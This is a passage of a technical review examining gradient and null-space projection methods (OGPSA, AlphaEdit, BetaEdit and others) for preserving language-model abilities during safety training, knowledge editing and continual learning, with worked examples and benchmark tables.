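| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.33 | 0.53 | 3.03 | 1.90 | 0.28 | 3.28 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 34.2 | 31.0 | 31.3 | 22.9 | 26.9 | 28.0 |
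| MMLU (academic subjects) | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| HHH (helpful, honest, harmless) | 88.8 | 88.4 | 89.0 | 86.6 | 84.5 | 85.0 |
| AdvGLUE (misleading wording) | 77.6 | 66.9 | 72.4 | 46.3 | 34.5 | 43.7 |
| "Average gain" | – | 33.98 | 42.74 | – | 19.74 | 32.98 |

In its headline result, OGPSA raised the average gain from 33.98% to 42.74% on Qwen and from 19.74% to 32.98% on Llama. The average combines safety and ability, taking the mean of ten relative changes from the original model. A relative change can be very large when the starting score is low. Qwen's rise on WildChat from 16.0 to 63.6 counts as a 297.5% gain, while its fall on MMLU from 73.5 to 70.6 counts as a 3.9% loss.

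SimpleQA distorts the comparison most. On Qwen, the difference between 0.53% and 3.03% of questions correct accounts for about 7.5 of the 8.8 points by which OGPSA improves the average gain. On Llama, SimpleQA adds 15.8 points, more than the total improvement of 13.2. The drop in WildChat refusals from 59.4% to 45.8% subtracts 8.6 points.

A plain average of the raw scores is a fairer measure, and OGPSA still does better on it. Safety training lowered Qwen's average on the six ability tests by 5.1 points without OGPSA and 1.9 with it. Llama's average fell by 6.3 and 1.4 points. For both models, the average of the four safety scores was nearly the same with and without OGPSA. This is good evidence that OGPSA reduces the alignment tax, mostly by preserving instruction-following and resistance to misleading wording. But it did not prevent every loss, and Qwen's MMLU score fell further with OGPSA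 than without it. The safety scores also don't measure whether the models refuse too much, because the XSTest figures exclude its harmless requests.

Refreshing the reference gradients during training helped with some abilities. When Sun and colleagues trained Qwen with DPO alone and computed these gradients only once, its SimpleQA score was 1.50%, no better than the 1.57% without projection. Refreshing them every five steps raised the score to 3.35%, but the MMLU score was highest with no refresh.

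The choice of reference data had a less clear effect. With SFT alone, projecting against the truthfulness gradient raised Qwen's SimpleQA score from 0.79% to 3.70%, while the helpfulness gradient raised it only to 1.16%. Sun and colleagues take such results as support for matching the reference data to the ability, but using 200 school maths problems raised the score almost as much, to 3.44%. Training on refusals may make the model decline ordinary questions, and a gradient from almost any set of short, correct answers may counteract this. If so, OGPSA is preventing excessive refusal more than protecting stored knowledge.

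### A few averages or every input

OGPSA's main experiments remove at most two directions from an update with billions of entries. Removing two random directions would barely change the update, so the results suggest that safety gradients have a substantial component along the two that OGPSA removes. Input projection removes far more directions; if the preserved inputs span 3,000 directions at a matrix, it removes all 3,000 from every row of the update.

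| | OGD | OGPSA | Input projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | Selected outputs on stored examples | Average loss on each reference set | Each edited matrix's output for every preserved input |
| Accuracy of the guarantee | First-order | First-order | Exact, with an exact null space |
| Effect of further training | Stored gradients go out of date | Gradients need regular refreshing | Recorded inputs stay correct if the proof's conditions hold |

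A constraint on an average also allows the loss on individual examples to change. Suppose two preserved examples have loss gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their average is (1, 0), so the update (0, 0.1) is allowed. To first order, it raises the first example's loss by 0.1 and lowers the second's by the same amount. OGPSA thus offers a first-order version of claim (c), about average loss, but no version of claim (b). *Go Beyond Your Means* (2025), an unlearning method, instead projects against the gradient of every example in a batch of retained data. That would block the update in this example, but each step protects only the current batch.

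Averaged Gradient Episodic Memory (A-GEM), an older method, uses a single constraint, which is easier to keep up to date than many. It recomputes one average gradient at every step and projects the new update only when it would raise the loss on old tasks. A-GEM outperformed both OGD and OGD+ on most of Bennani and colleagues' benchmarks, which they attribute to its more up-to-date gradient. Hess and colleagues combined this kind of projection with replay in preregistered experiments on image tasks and found no clear and consistent benefit over replay alone.

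Sun and colleagues also compared OGPSA with GPM, which projects against inputs, when training Qwen with SFT alone. The average of the six ability scores was 56.9 before training, 53.7 after ordinary SFT, 54.5 with GPM and 55.7 with OGPSA. OGPSA therefore protected ability somewhat better here, despite its weaker theorem. GPM kept slightly more of the safety gain on WildChat, where the model refused 61.6% of toxic requests with GPM and 57.6% with OGPSA. Training took 1 hour 49 minutes with ordinary SFT, 2 hours 56 minutes with OGPSA, and 4 hours 5 minutes with replay, which mixed in 10,000 general examples.

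## First condition: preserved inputs must leave room for an edit

An exact projection leaves every preserved output unchanged, but it may also leave the editor with nothing to change. In the earlier three-dimensional example, the preserved inputs were (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and the editor could still adjust the third weight. Suppose the editor now adds (0, 1, 1) to the preservation set. An update (a, b, c) has to satisfy

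a = 0, a + b = 0, b + c = 0,

so a, b and c are all zero. The three inputs span the whole space, P is zero, and the only exact solution is no edit.

The same count works for any matrix. If it has d columns and the preserved inputs have rank r, the null space has d − r dimensions, and the editor can choose new outputs for at most d − r independent inputs. Each preserved input that is not a linear combination of the earlier ones lowers that limit by one.

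### Counting directions in a real layer

In the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, the matrix that AlphaEdit changes has 14,336 columns, one for each entry of the feed-forward block's intermediate vector. The K₀ that Fang and colleagues describe has 100,000 columns, about seven times the number needed to fill that space. If a preservation set has a column for every token, 72 texts of 200 tokens each supply more than 14,336 vectors, enough to fill the space. The matrices at the entrance to each block take inputs of only 4,096 numbers, so 21 texts of that length are enough, and NSPO uses 1,000 texts.

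A set of vectors can outnumber the dimensions of a space without spanning it, as (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) do, since they span only a line. For real activation vectors, however, *BetaEdit* reports that K₀K₀ᵀ typically has full rank, so all its eigenvalues are positive and its exact null space contains only the zero vector. Claim (a) then rules out any change to the weight matrix.

Preserving fewer inputs would keep the guarantee exact. A thousand independent vectors would use only 7% of the 14,336 directions. But the proof for a whole network requires a vector for every token, so a thousand vectors would cover only five texts of 200 tokens each.

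### The cost of treating small eigenvalues as zero

Editors usually get around the rank limit by treating small eigenvalues as zero. As a result, the projected update still causes some change on preserved inputs. This change, called leakage, has a simple upper bound.

Let u₁, …, u_d be the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, with eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d, and let τ be the largest eigenvalue that the editor treats as zero. The projector keeps the directions with λᵢ ≤ τ. Because the eigenvectors are perpendicular, the total squared leakage is a sum over the directions kept:

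‖ΔPK₀‖² = Σ λᵢ‖Δuᵢ‖².

Replacing each λᵢ with τ can only raise the sum, so

‖ΔPK₀‖² ≤ τ‖ΔP‖² ≤ τ‖Δ‖².

With the third preserved input added, the example has eigenvalues of about 3.25, 1.55 and 0.20. If the editor treats 0.20 as zero, one direction becomes available for the edit. Projecting the earlier safety update of (0.5, −0.2, 0.4) onto that direction gives about (0.19, −0.34, 0.43).

| Preserved input | Change under the raw update | Change under the projected update |
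|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | +0.50 | +0.19 |
| (1, 1, 0) | +0.30 | −0.15 |
| (0, 1, 1) | +0.20 | +0.08 |
| Total squared change | 0.38 | 0.07 |

The upper limit here is 0.20 × 0.45, or about 0.09. Projection has removed most of the disturbance, but every preserved output has changed.

The exact theorem holds for an update of any size, but this limit grows with the square of the update's length. Doubling an update doubles each change in output, so it quadruples the total squared leakage. An editor using an approximate null space therefore has to control the update's size as well as its direction.

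### Sums, averages and rare inputs

The meaning of τ depends on whether the editor applies it to K₀K₀ᵀ, which is a sum over the preserved inputs, or to an average. Many programs divide K₀K₀ᵀ by the number of columns, n, which also divides every eigenvalue by n. A threshold of τ on the averaged matrix limits the average squared leakage per preserved input to τ‖Δ‖², so the total squared leakage can be n times as large.

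For 100,000 inputs, applying a threshold of 0.01 to the sum keeps the typical (root-mean-square) change in output below about 0.0003 times the update's length, while applying it to the average allows a change of up to 0.1 times that length. Fang and colleagues write their matrix as a sum, but *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* describes AlphaEdit's projector in terms of an average, so the threshold probably applies to the average.

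Applying a fixed threshold to an average also protects rare inputs less than common ones. Suppose only one of 100,000 preserved inputs has any component along some direction. That component's squared length would have to exceed 1,000 for the averaged eigenvalue to exceed 0.01. Otherwise, the projector leaves the direction open to edits, and an edit can substantially change the output for that input while the average leakage stays tiny. Copying the rare text many times into the preservation set would raise the eigenvalue and protect that text better.

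### Leakage over thousands of edits

Leakage builds up over many successive edits. The sum of 2,000 updates of equal length is 2,000 times as long as one update if they all point the same way, but only about 45 times as long if they are all orthogonal to each other. The limit on leakage grows in proportion to the length of the sum.

*BetaEdit* measured leakage in Llama 3 through 2,000 successive CounterFact edits. AlphaEdit's leakage kept growing and was often larger than that of MEMIT, which has no projector. This can happen because AlphaEdit drops MEMIT's penalty on changes to preserved outputs. When the null space is approximate, AlphaEdit restrains leakage only indirectly, through its general penalty on the size of the update.

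The paper proves that, for MEMIT-style edits that do not conflict, a penalty on disturbing earlier edits also makes the combined weight change smaller. Edits do not conflict if no two updates have a negative inner product, which excludes cases where one edit partly undoes another. The squared length of the combined change equals the sum of the updates' squared lengths plus twice the inner products between them. The penalty turns each new update away from the keys of earlier ones, which shrinks those inner products. The theorem concerns only the size of the weight change, and a smaller change lowers the limit on leakage but not necessarily the leakage itself.

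Other ways of making updates smaller worked less well. Doubling the strength of MEMIT's preservation penalty, penalising changes at random keys, and deleting the smallest entries of each update all reduced the total weight change somewhat, but they also noticeably lowered edit success.

BetaEdit makes two changes to AlphaEdit. It restores the penalty on leakage, and every 1,000 edits it recomputes the projector so that the protected subspace includes the keys of earlier edits. The table shows results on Llama 3 for CounterFact edits made one at a time. All three methods penalise disturbance to earlier edits. An answer counts only if it is the model's most probable one, a stricter test than Fang and colleagues used.

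| Llama 3 (%) | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | BetaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful edits, after 300 | 99.3 | 97.3 | 96.8 |
| Successful edits, after 5,000 | 87.1 | 0 | 89.0 |
| Successful edits, after 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 73.2 |
| Facts about other subjects still correct, after 300 | 21.5 | 19.4 | 19.0 |
| Facts about other subjects still correct, after 5,000 | 14.4 | 0 | 15.1 |
| Facts about other subjects still correct, after 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 10.2 |

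BetaEdit was the only method that still worked on Llama 3 after 10,000 edits. AlphaEdit collapsed earlier. Fang and colleagues had reported stable scores for it after 3,000 edits, but they made those edits 100 at a time, which means far fewer separate updates. On GPT-J, an older model, AlphaEdit still succeeded on 82.6% of edits after 10,000, compared with 86.0% for BetaEdit.

Removing the leakage penalty from BetaEdit made Llama 3 and a small Qwen3 model collapse within 5,000 edits on both datasets tested, which is good evidence that leakage matters in practice. But using a penalty gives up the original promise, because it trades damage against edit success, as MEMIT does. The last row of the table shows the damage. The unedited model answered 21.8% of those prompts correctly, and the model edited with BetaEdit answered fewer than half as many. Much of this loss did not show up on MMLU,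 a general exam, where the BetaEdit model still scored 57.4 after 10,000 edits, compared with 10.0 for the collapsed versions.

### How much AlphaEdit's projector does

If AlphaEdit's null space is only approximate, its good results may come more from other parts of the method. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FisherEdit*. They found that in Llama 3, only a few dozen of the 14,336 directions had eigenvalues above AlphaEdit's default threshold. The projector removes these and keeps the rest, well over 99%, so it is nearly the identity matrix.

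They then switched off the projector and left the penalty on update size unchanged. Edit success, success on reworded prompts and preservation of neighbouring facts stayed close to their previous values at most of the penalty strengths tested.

Changing the strength of the penalty had a much larger effect. AlphaEdit's published strength is 1. At 0.00001, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude as editing went on, and the scores collapsed. At 0.001 and above, the updates stayed bounded. The penalty is therefore necessary to keep the updates bounded, but tuning it within the stable range preserves little more. Between 0.001 and 1, the average of the three scores varied by 0.8 points on Llama 3, 1.6 on Qwen2.5 and 0.4 on Olmo 3.

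A stronger projector did not solve the problem either. When Yang and colleagues lowered the threshold so that the projector removed more directions, neighbouring facts survived better but edit success fell sharply. They attribute the drop to the new facts needing some of the same directions.

FisherEdit, their alternative, drops the projector and penalises changes to each weight according to its estimated importance, measured by how sensitive the loss on 1,000 MMLU questions is to that weight. Their results for 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 also let us check AlphaEdit's projector directly. Every row below uses a nominal penalty strength of 0.001.

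| Score (%) | Edit success | Reworded prompts | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform penalty, no projector | 99.90 | 91.02 | 72.22 |
| Uniform penalty with AlphaEdit's projector | 99.90 | 90.77 | 74.95 |
| FisherEdit | 99.90 | 90.92 | 75.68 |

The projector appears to save 2.7 points of neighbouring knowledge with almost no loss to the edits. A small benefit is plausible, because the few dozen directions it removes are the ones in which preserved inputs have the largest squared components. These are single runs, though, and the order of the edits affects the scores. When the researchers shuffled the order and averaged over three runs, FisherEdit's advantage in preservation almost disappeared: it scored 73.91 on neighbouring facts, against 73.75 for AlphaEdit at its published penalty strength. The paper's account of what is wrong with AlphaEdit is more convincing than its proposed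 fix.

Yang and colleagues ran the cleaner test of what the default projector contributes, because they held the size penalty fixed and removed only the projector. Fang and colleagues' own tests seem to conflict with their result, since adding the projection to MEMIT, PRUNE and RECT brought large gains. But those methods were already collapsing after 2,000 edits, so anything that stabilised them would have raised their scores a great deal. Comparing AlphaEdit with MEMIT also changes more than the projector, because MEMIT's formula has K₀K₀ᵀ inside the inverse, where AlphaEdit's has the identity matrix from its size penalty. Yang and colleagues' test doesn't show that a projector is useless in a method with no comparable penalty.

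Ikram and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that input projection is too restrictive. They prove that, for a single feed-forward matrix, an exact version of their own constraint, which is based on the curvature of the loss, allows every update that exact input projection allows. The reverse need not hold. If the rest of the network doesn't use one of the matrix's outputs, changing the weights that produce it does no harm, but input projection still forbids the change.

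Both complaints can be true because they are about different projectors. With a full-rank K₀, the exact null space allows no edit, while AlphaEdit's approximate one allows nearly every edit. Changing the threshold eases one problem but worsens the other. The proof by Ikram and colleagues covers only exact null spaces, so it does not show that AlphaEdit, with its loose threshold, allows fewer updates in practice than their method does.

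### When an edit needs the same directions as preserved inputs

Whether the edit can use the free space matters more than how much there is. Suppose an editor wants to change the output for an input k by a vector r. If k lies inside the protected subspace, no exact update can do this, however many other directions are free.

If k lies mostly inside the protected subspace, the edit is possible but needs a large update. The shortest exact update has length ‖r‖/‖Pk‖, which grows without limit as Pk shrinks. In the original example, with (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) preserved, raising the output for (1, 0, 0.1) by 2 requires the update (0, 0, 20). This leaves both preserved outputs unchanged but adds 20 to the output for (1, 0, 1), which the editor never recorded. AlphaEdit's size penalty avoids such extreme updates by leaving the edit incomplete.

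When the preserved inputs span the whole space, any edit at k causes some leakage, and standard least-squares algebra gives the minimum. Among all updates that change the output for k by exactly r, the smallest possible total squared leakage is

‖r‖² / (kᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹k).

If the preserved inputs are (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and the editor wants to raise the output for k = (0, 0, 1) by 1, the formula gives a minimum of ⅓ for the largest change to any preserved output. The update (⅓, −⅔, 1) achieves this minimum, changing the three preserved outputs by ⅓, −⅓ and ⅓. No projector or threshold can do better, so the editor can reduce the damage only by accepting a smaller change at k or by protecting less.

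The minimum leakage is low when k points mainly along directions with small eigenvalues, and high when it points along directions in which preserved inputs have large components. An editor can compute it for a sample of harmful prompts before training starts. A high value would show that exact edits at those inputs must disturb that one matrix's recorded outputs, but it wouldn't show that the model loses any ability.

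In real models, edits fail more often when their keys overlap with those of other prompts. AlphaEdit and similar methods normally edit the key at the last token of the fact's subject, such as "Assam". *BetaEdit* also tested editing at the last token of the prompt, which is often a common word such as "is" and therefore produces similar keys in many prompts. Even with a penalty on disturbing earlier edits, only 54.7% of these edits to Llama 3 succeeded after 300 edits, compared with 96.8% at subject tokens. After 2,000 edits, the success rates were 0% and 95.6%. A refusal has to apply to requests about many subjects, and it may be determined at tokens that occur in every conversation, such as the marker that opens the model's turn. Safety edits may therefore resemble edits at the prompt's last token more than edits at the subject.

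A safety edit relies on overlap between keys to cover reworded and translated requests, but the same overlap carries it to harmless requests with similar keys. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* calculates how much of an English edit reaches the key for the same fact in another language. With ROME on Llama 3.1, the share peaked at about 40% for German and stayed below 8% for Hindi and Urdu. AlphaEdit's English edits to CounterFact facts made the new answer more likely than the old one in 97.0% of English tests, 89.6% of German ones and 54.1% of Urdu ones. Keys are only part of the explanation, because the change that the output needs also differs between languages.

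### A theorem about locality and generalisation

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, presents this conflict as an impossibility theorem. It starts from the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks store more features than they have dimensions by giving the features directions that are nearly, but not quite, orthogonal. In Guo's model, a matrix stores n features. Each has a key of length about 1 in a space of d dimensions, with n greater than d, and the inner product of any two keys is at most c/√d in size, for some constant c. An edit generalises perfectly if it makes exactly the desired change r at the edited feature's key, and it is perfectly local if it changes nothing at the other keys. The theorem states that a perfectly general edit disturbs the other features by an average of at least

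(c/√d) × (1 − d/n) × ‖r‖.

The impossibility result holds as long as the other keys span the space, because it then restates the rank limit. The size of the disturbance is less certain, because the assumption sets an upper limit on the overlap between keys, but the proof uses that same quantity as a lower limit. The proof also assumes that features still disturbed after the best correction are disturbed as much as they were before.

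The least-squares formula gives a similar result without those steps. If the edited feature is typical, the smallest possible root-mean-square disturbance to the others is about

‖r‖ × √((1 − d/n)/d).

With Guo's figures for Llama-2 7B (d = 4,096 and n/d = 2.1), this is about 1.1% of the size of the edit. The disturbance from one edit is small but cannot be zero, and it shrinks as the number of dimensions grows.

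Guo goes further and derives a budget for the number of edits a model can take:

budget = t√d / (cη(1 − d/n)),

where t is the disturbance that the editor will tolerate and η is the average size of an edit. For Llama-2 7B the result is about 13. Observations fit this roughly. With ROME, the model retained 90.8% of a set of unrelated facts after 10 edits and 84.1% after 15. In four models of different sizes, the predicted and observed budgets agreed to within one edit.

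However, the agreement for Llama-2 7B only partly tests the theory, because Guo chose t to match the point at which measurable losses appear on the same kind of facts. Raising t from 0.05 to 0.15 raises the budget from 6 to 19 edits. The formula also adds up disturbances as if they all pointed the same way, although the proof describes edits as independent. Independent disturbances partly cancel, so the same figures would give a budget of about 85. For MEMIT, which spreads its edits over three layers, Guo predicts a budget of 38, but retention had already fallen to 83.7% after 25 edits.

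The choice of d = 4,096 is also doubtful. That is the width of the vectors that pass between blocks, but ROME and MEMIT edit a matrix whose input in Llama-2 7B has 11,008 entries. Guo's ratio implies about 8,600 features, which would fit into 11,008 dimensions without overlapping, so the theorem would not apply. The real number of features may be far higher. The full-rank K₀ reported in *BetaEdit* is more direct evidence that the keys span the space.

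Guo argues that methods that exceed the budget relax one of its conditions, for example by storing facts outside the weights. AlphaEdit makes thousands of edits within the weights, but it does not meet the theorem's standard for either generalisation or locality. Its size penalty leaves edits slightly incomplete, and it loses knowledge about neighbouring subjects. Its results are therefore compatible with the trade-off, but they show that a model can take more than 13 useful edits.

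## Second condition: training must keep updates within the allowed directions

The theorem about projected updates applies to the total change in a weight matrix from the start to the end of training. Even with a correct projector and many allowed directions left, training can break the guarantee, because a training program does more to a gradient than multiply it by a learning rate.

### Adam can undo the projection

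Take a matrix with one row, W = (3, 1), and one preserved input, x = (0.8, 0.6). The output is 3. If the projected gradient is g = (0.6, −0.8), it is orthogonal to x, because 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. A plain gradient step of −ηg therefore leaves the output at 3 for any learning rate η.

Most developers train language models with Adam, which keeps two running averages for each weight: m, of the gradient, and v, of the squared gradient. Its step is

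−η m / (√v + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. At the first step, after a correction for starting both averages at zero, m equals the gradient and √v equals its absolute value. Every weight with a non-zero gradient therefore moves by almost exactly η, however large or small that gradient is. In the example, Adam's step is −η(1, −1), which is not orthogonal to x.

| Step with η = 0.1 | Change to W | Output for x |
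|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent on g | (−0.06, 0.08) | 3 |
| Adam on g | (−0.1, 0.1) | 2.98 |
| Adam on g, then projection | (−0.084, 0.112) | 3 |

Some published proofs do not cover the second row. *Continuous Subspace Optimization for Continual Learning* (2025), for example, expresses the total change as −η times a sum of projected gradients, which is true only for plain gradient descent. NSPO's guarantee is also limited to plain gradient descent.

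One fix is to project the step Adam computes, as Adam-NSCL does. Another is to build P into the formula for the edited matrix, as NSRU does. *CurvDelta* (Xiao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this second fix works with any training algorithm.

### How much the order matters

In *Towards Continual Learning*, Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Their method protects each weight matrix's leading singular directions (the input and output directions along which the matrix acts most strongly) rather than a set of recorded inputs. Adam interferes with both kinds of projection in the same way. The researchers protected 99% of the directions and trained the model for 60 steps on eight examples, which every version learned almost perfectly.

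| What they projected | Share of the weight change in protected directions | Rise in loss on unrelated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 13.0 |
| The gradient, before Adam | 69% | 0.72 |
| The gradient and Adam's step | 0% | 3.28 |
| Adam's step only | 0% | 0.13 |

The 69% figure is partly due to the strict setting. Protecting 99% of the directions on both the input and output sides leaves only about 0.01% of each matrix's degrees of freedom free to change, so almost any stray change to the weights falls in a protected direction.

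The third version had no leakage but did more damage than the second, probably because of the size of its steps. Adam divides by the recent size of the gradient, so it turns even a small projected gradient into a full-sized step. In the fourth version, Adam processes the whole gradient, and projecting its output then makes the step much smaller. Staying within the allowed directions protects only what the projector covers, so large steps can still harm everything else.

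Adam causes a different problem for methods that shrink the gradient along protected directions instead of removing it. If a method halves the gradient there, √v also halves, and dividing by it doubles the step, which cancels the protection. *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that removing a fraction α of the gradient raises the effective learning rate in that direction by a factor of 1/(1 − α). The derivation treats the direction as a single weight, so it is approximate for real networks, but its prediction was within 8% of the measured factor in a model with 256 million weights.

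Their repair computes v from the original gradient and m from the modified one. When the model learned eight kinds of text in turn, their measure of forgetting was 12.6 without protection, 11.0 with ordinary projection and 9.1 with the repair. Adam's division is only part of the problem, though, because on a harder sequence, whose tasks overlapped heavily, the repair alone made forgetting worse than no protection (14.1 against 13.2). The repair helped there only when the method also weakened the projection as overlap increased, which lowered forgetting to 9.4.

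Four existing projection methods scored 12.5 to 12.8 on the harder sequence, hardly better than no protection. One of them was Adam-NSCL. Hu and colleagues classify it as a method that changes the gradient before Adam, but the original method projects Adam's step, so their result may not apply to it.

### When projecting last is worse

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*, found that the opposite order worked better for a constraint on loss gradients. They trained Mistral-7B to label the sentiment of sentences with codes, and removed the part of each update that would raise the loss on old examples. When they applied this constraint to the gradient before Adam, the model kept 97.8% of the old answers it had got right before training. When they applied it to Adam's step, the model kept 7.1%, compared with 5.4% after ordinary training. On two further sets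 of 60 old questions, the model kept an average of 54.6% with the constraint before Adam and 3.7% with the constraint on Adam's step.

This is consistent with the theorem about inputs, which holds only if the final step is orthogonal to every preserved input. Ma and colleagues constrained the first-order change in an average loss, which removes one direction from a step with millions of entries and leaves nearly all of the step in place. In a related experiment, all 8,192 projected updates met their constraint to within a small tolerance, yet Mistral kept only about 4% of its old answers. Meeting the constraint therefore does not show that the model has kept its behaviour.

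The final score can also miss temporary damage. When the constraint was applied before Adam, the share of old answers fell to 29.9% after 16 of the 128 updates and recovered later.

### Weight decay and other changes after the projection

Many training programs also apply weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step to keep them from growing. The common "decoupled" form multiplies W by 1 − ηλ, where λ sets the strength of the decay. *Towards a Principled Muon under μP* (2026) notes that this factor can pull a model away from a solution even when the rest of the step is close to zero.

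Each step of weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, so a preserved output Wx becomes (1 − ηλ)Wx. With η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, 1,000 steps shrink the preserved outputs by about 1%, so the output of 3 in the example becomes 2.97. This happens even if P is zero, so the projected edit changes nothing.

The editor can switch off weight decay for the edited matrices, project the whole step, including the decay, or apply the decay only to the update. *Learning in the Null Space* (2026) takes the third approach. It builds each update from directions in which old inputs have little energy and shrinks only the coefficients of those directions. The decay then pulls the model back towards its original weights, which also limits the leakage from an approximate null space.

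Combining edits can also break the guarantee. *FedAlphaEdit* considers institutions that edit copies of the same model and send their updates to a server. Each update has the form DP, which gives zero on the preserved inputs. An existing merging method multiplies each update on the right by a different matrix M, and DPM may not give zero on those inputs. When ten clients each made 500 edits to GPT-2 XL, the part of the merged update outside the null space had 14% of the whole update's norm. Edit success was 79.7%, compared with 97.1% when the same edits were made in one place, and accuracy on neighbouring facts fell from 64.4% to 60.2%. A plain average would have kept the guarantee, because the average of updates that give zero on the preserved inputs also gives zero on them.

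Rounding matters much less. Ma and colleagues rounded a projected adapter's factors to 16-bit numbers and found that less than a millionth of its squared length lay in protected directions.

### Stored inputs that go out of date

A projector also stops preserving outputs if the preserved texts begin to produce different inputs. Let W = (3, 1) and the preserved input be x = (1, 1), so the output is 4. The update Δ = (2, −2) is orthogonal to x and leaves the output at 4. If training also raises a normalisation gain so that the first entry of x grows by 10%, the same text produces the input (1.1, 1), and the edited matrix gives 4.5.

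The original weights' response to the new input accounts for 0.3 of this rise, and CWAC's penalty is meant to limit this effect. The other 0.2 comes from the update, because it is not orthogonal to the new input. An unprojected change to a bias or an earlier weight matrix has the same effect on every later layer that receives the altered vectors.

Recording the inputs again does not undo the drift, because a projector built from (1.1, 1) would keep the output at 4.5 instead of returning it to 4. The editor has to prevent the drift or use the original model's outputs as targets in further training. *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* (2022) notes that interference between tasks also spoils later estimates of the null space, which causes more forgetting. *Keep Moving* (2023) describes an algorithm for a small linear network that recomputes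 three null spaces at every weight update because the weights keep changing. Doing this for every matrix in a large language model would take a great deal of computation.

Stored gradients go out of date even when training obeys its constraint exactly. Ma and colleagues give an example with two weights, in which the old loss is half the squared distance from the origin. The program stores the gradient at the starting point and takes ten steps at right angles to it, each a tenth as long as the starting point's distance from the origin. Every step satisfies the constraint, but together they double the old loss.

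### Less room with each task

A developer who edits a model repeatedly may want to protect the results of each round. Continual-learning methods do this by adding the new task's main input directions to the protected subspace, which leaves fewer directions for the next task. If each round reserved 300 new directions in a matrix with 4,096 inputs, none would be left after 14 rounds. *The Ideal Continual Learner* (2023) points out that the null spaces of several earlier tasks may share no direction.

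The remaining directions may also be of little use for learning the new task. *BISECT* (2026) considers updates of the form QP, where a fixed matrix P (here not a square projector) selects r directions and training adjusts only Q. If the new task's inputs have a total squared component of at most ε along each of these directions, the gradient for Q is at most √(rε) times the gradient for the matrix's outputs. With r = 16 and ε = 0.0001, the limit is 4%. Adam can enlarge these gradients, but the matrix still needs very large weight changes to alter its outputs on the new task. The paper uses this result to explain why null-space methods lose accuracy on image collections that differ from standard ones.

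*Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* relaxes the constraint by allowing small steps along protected directions. It gives each direction an importance of

(α + 1)σ / (ασ + σ_max),

where σ measures how strongly old inputs use the direction, σ_max is the largest such value and α is a setting. Training keeps the rest of the gradient. With α = 1, a direction half as strong as the strongest has an importance of two thirds, so a third of the gradient remains. However, importance adds up over tasks to a maximum of 1, so the method eventually freezes the directions that many tasks use. Since this is a partial projection, Adam can also cancel it in the way that Hu and colleagues describe.

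Other relaxations weaken the protection of the old tasks most closely related to the new one. Another reason to relax strict projection, according to Hess and colleagues, is that it stops new training from improving old skills.

Chavan and colleagues recompute the protected directions from the current weights during training, which allows updates in new directions but weakens protection of the original model. With a refresh every ten steps, Qwen3-8B learned new subjects about as well as it did under ordinary fine-tuning. Refreshing reduced prior ability by about 3 to 5 points more than keeping the original directions did. In a comparison of model sizes, ordinary fine-tuning reduced it by 30 to 40 points. A model can therefore learn one new subject with very little room to change its weights, at least when the method protects directions in the weights.

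Keeping the protected subspace fixed preserves room for new updates but does not protect what the model learns later. Ma and colleagues used OPLoRA, which keeps the subspace fixed, to train Mistral on news classification, then sentiment classification, then information extraction. The original directions remained almost exactly protected, but accuracy fell from 85.9% to 74.2% on news and from 93.0% to 70.3% on sentiment. With 10% replay, each fell by less than 2 points. The experiment had only two runs per method.

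AlphaEdit also keeps its projector fixed, and relies on a penalty to protect earlier edits. Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEdit*, retested the first 100 edits to Llama-3-8B after 2,000 edits made one at a time. With AlphaEdit, accuracy on those 100 had fallen by 53%. With EvoEdit, which removes the directions used by each batch of edits from the space available to later ones, it had fallen by 2%. After 10,000 edits made 100 at a time, 98.3% of EvoEdit's edits succeeded, compared with 66.8% of AlphaEdit's. If each edit reserves one direction, 10,000 edits use up most of the 14,336 directions in an edited matrix, so this protection cannot continue indefinitely.

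### AlphaEdit after 10,000 edits

Suresh and Hariharan ran AlphaEdit's official code and extended its tests from 3,000 edits to 10,000. At 2,000 edits, their results closely matched the published ones. On Llama3-8B, 99.3% of CounterFact edits made the new answer more likely than the old one, compared with the published 98.9%. The correct answer remained more likely for 69.0% of prompts about related subjects, compared with the published 67.9%. Results for GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and on ZsRE, also matched.

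The next table shows the share of edits that made the new answer more likely. A model that ranked the two answers at random would score 50%.

| Successful edits (%) | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 15.7 | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 7.8 | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT2-XL | 22.1 | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 11.2 | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |

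All four models scored at chance after 5,000 edits. GPT-J then recovered almost completely and Llama3-8B partly. The Llama3-8B result at 10,000 edits is probably reliable because it is close to the 66.8% that Lyu and colleagues measured.

General ability declined on a different schedule. These are F1 scores for Llama3-8B, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Llama3-8B | Before editing | 3,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 6,000 edits | 8,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
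|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
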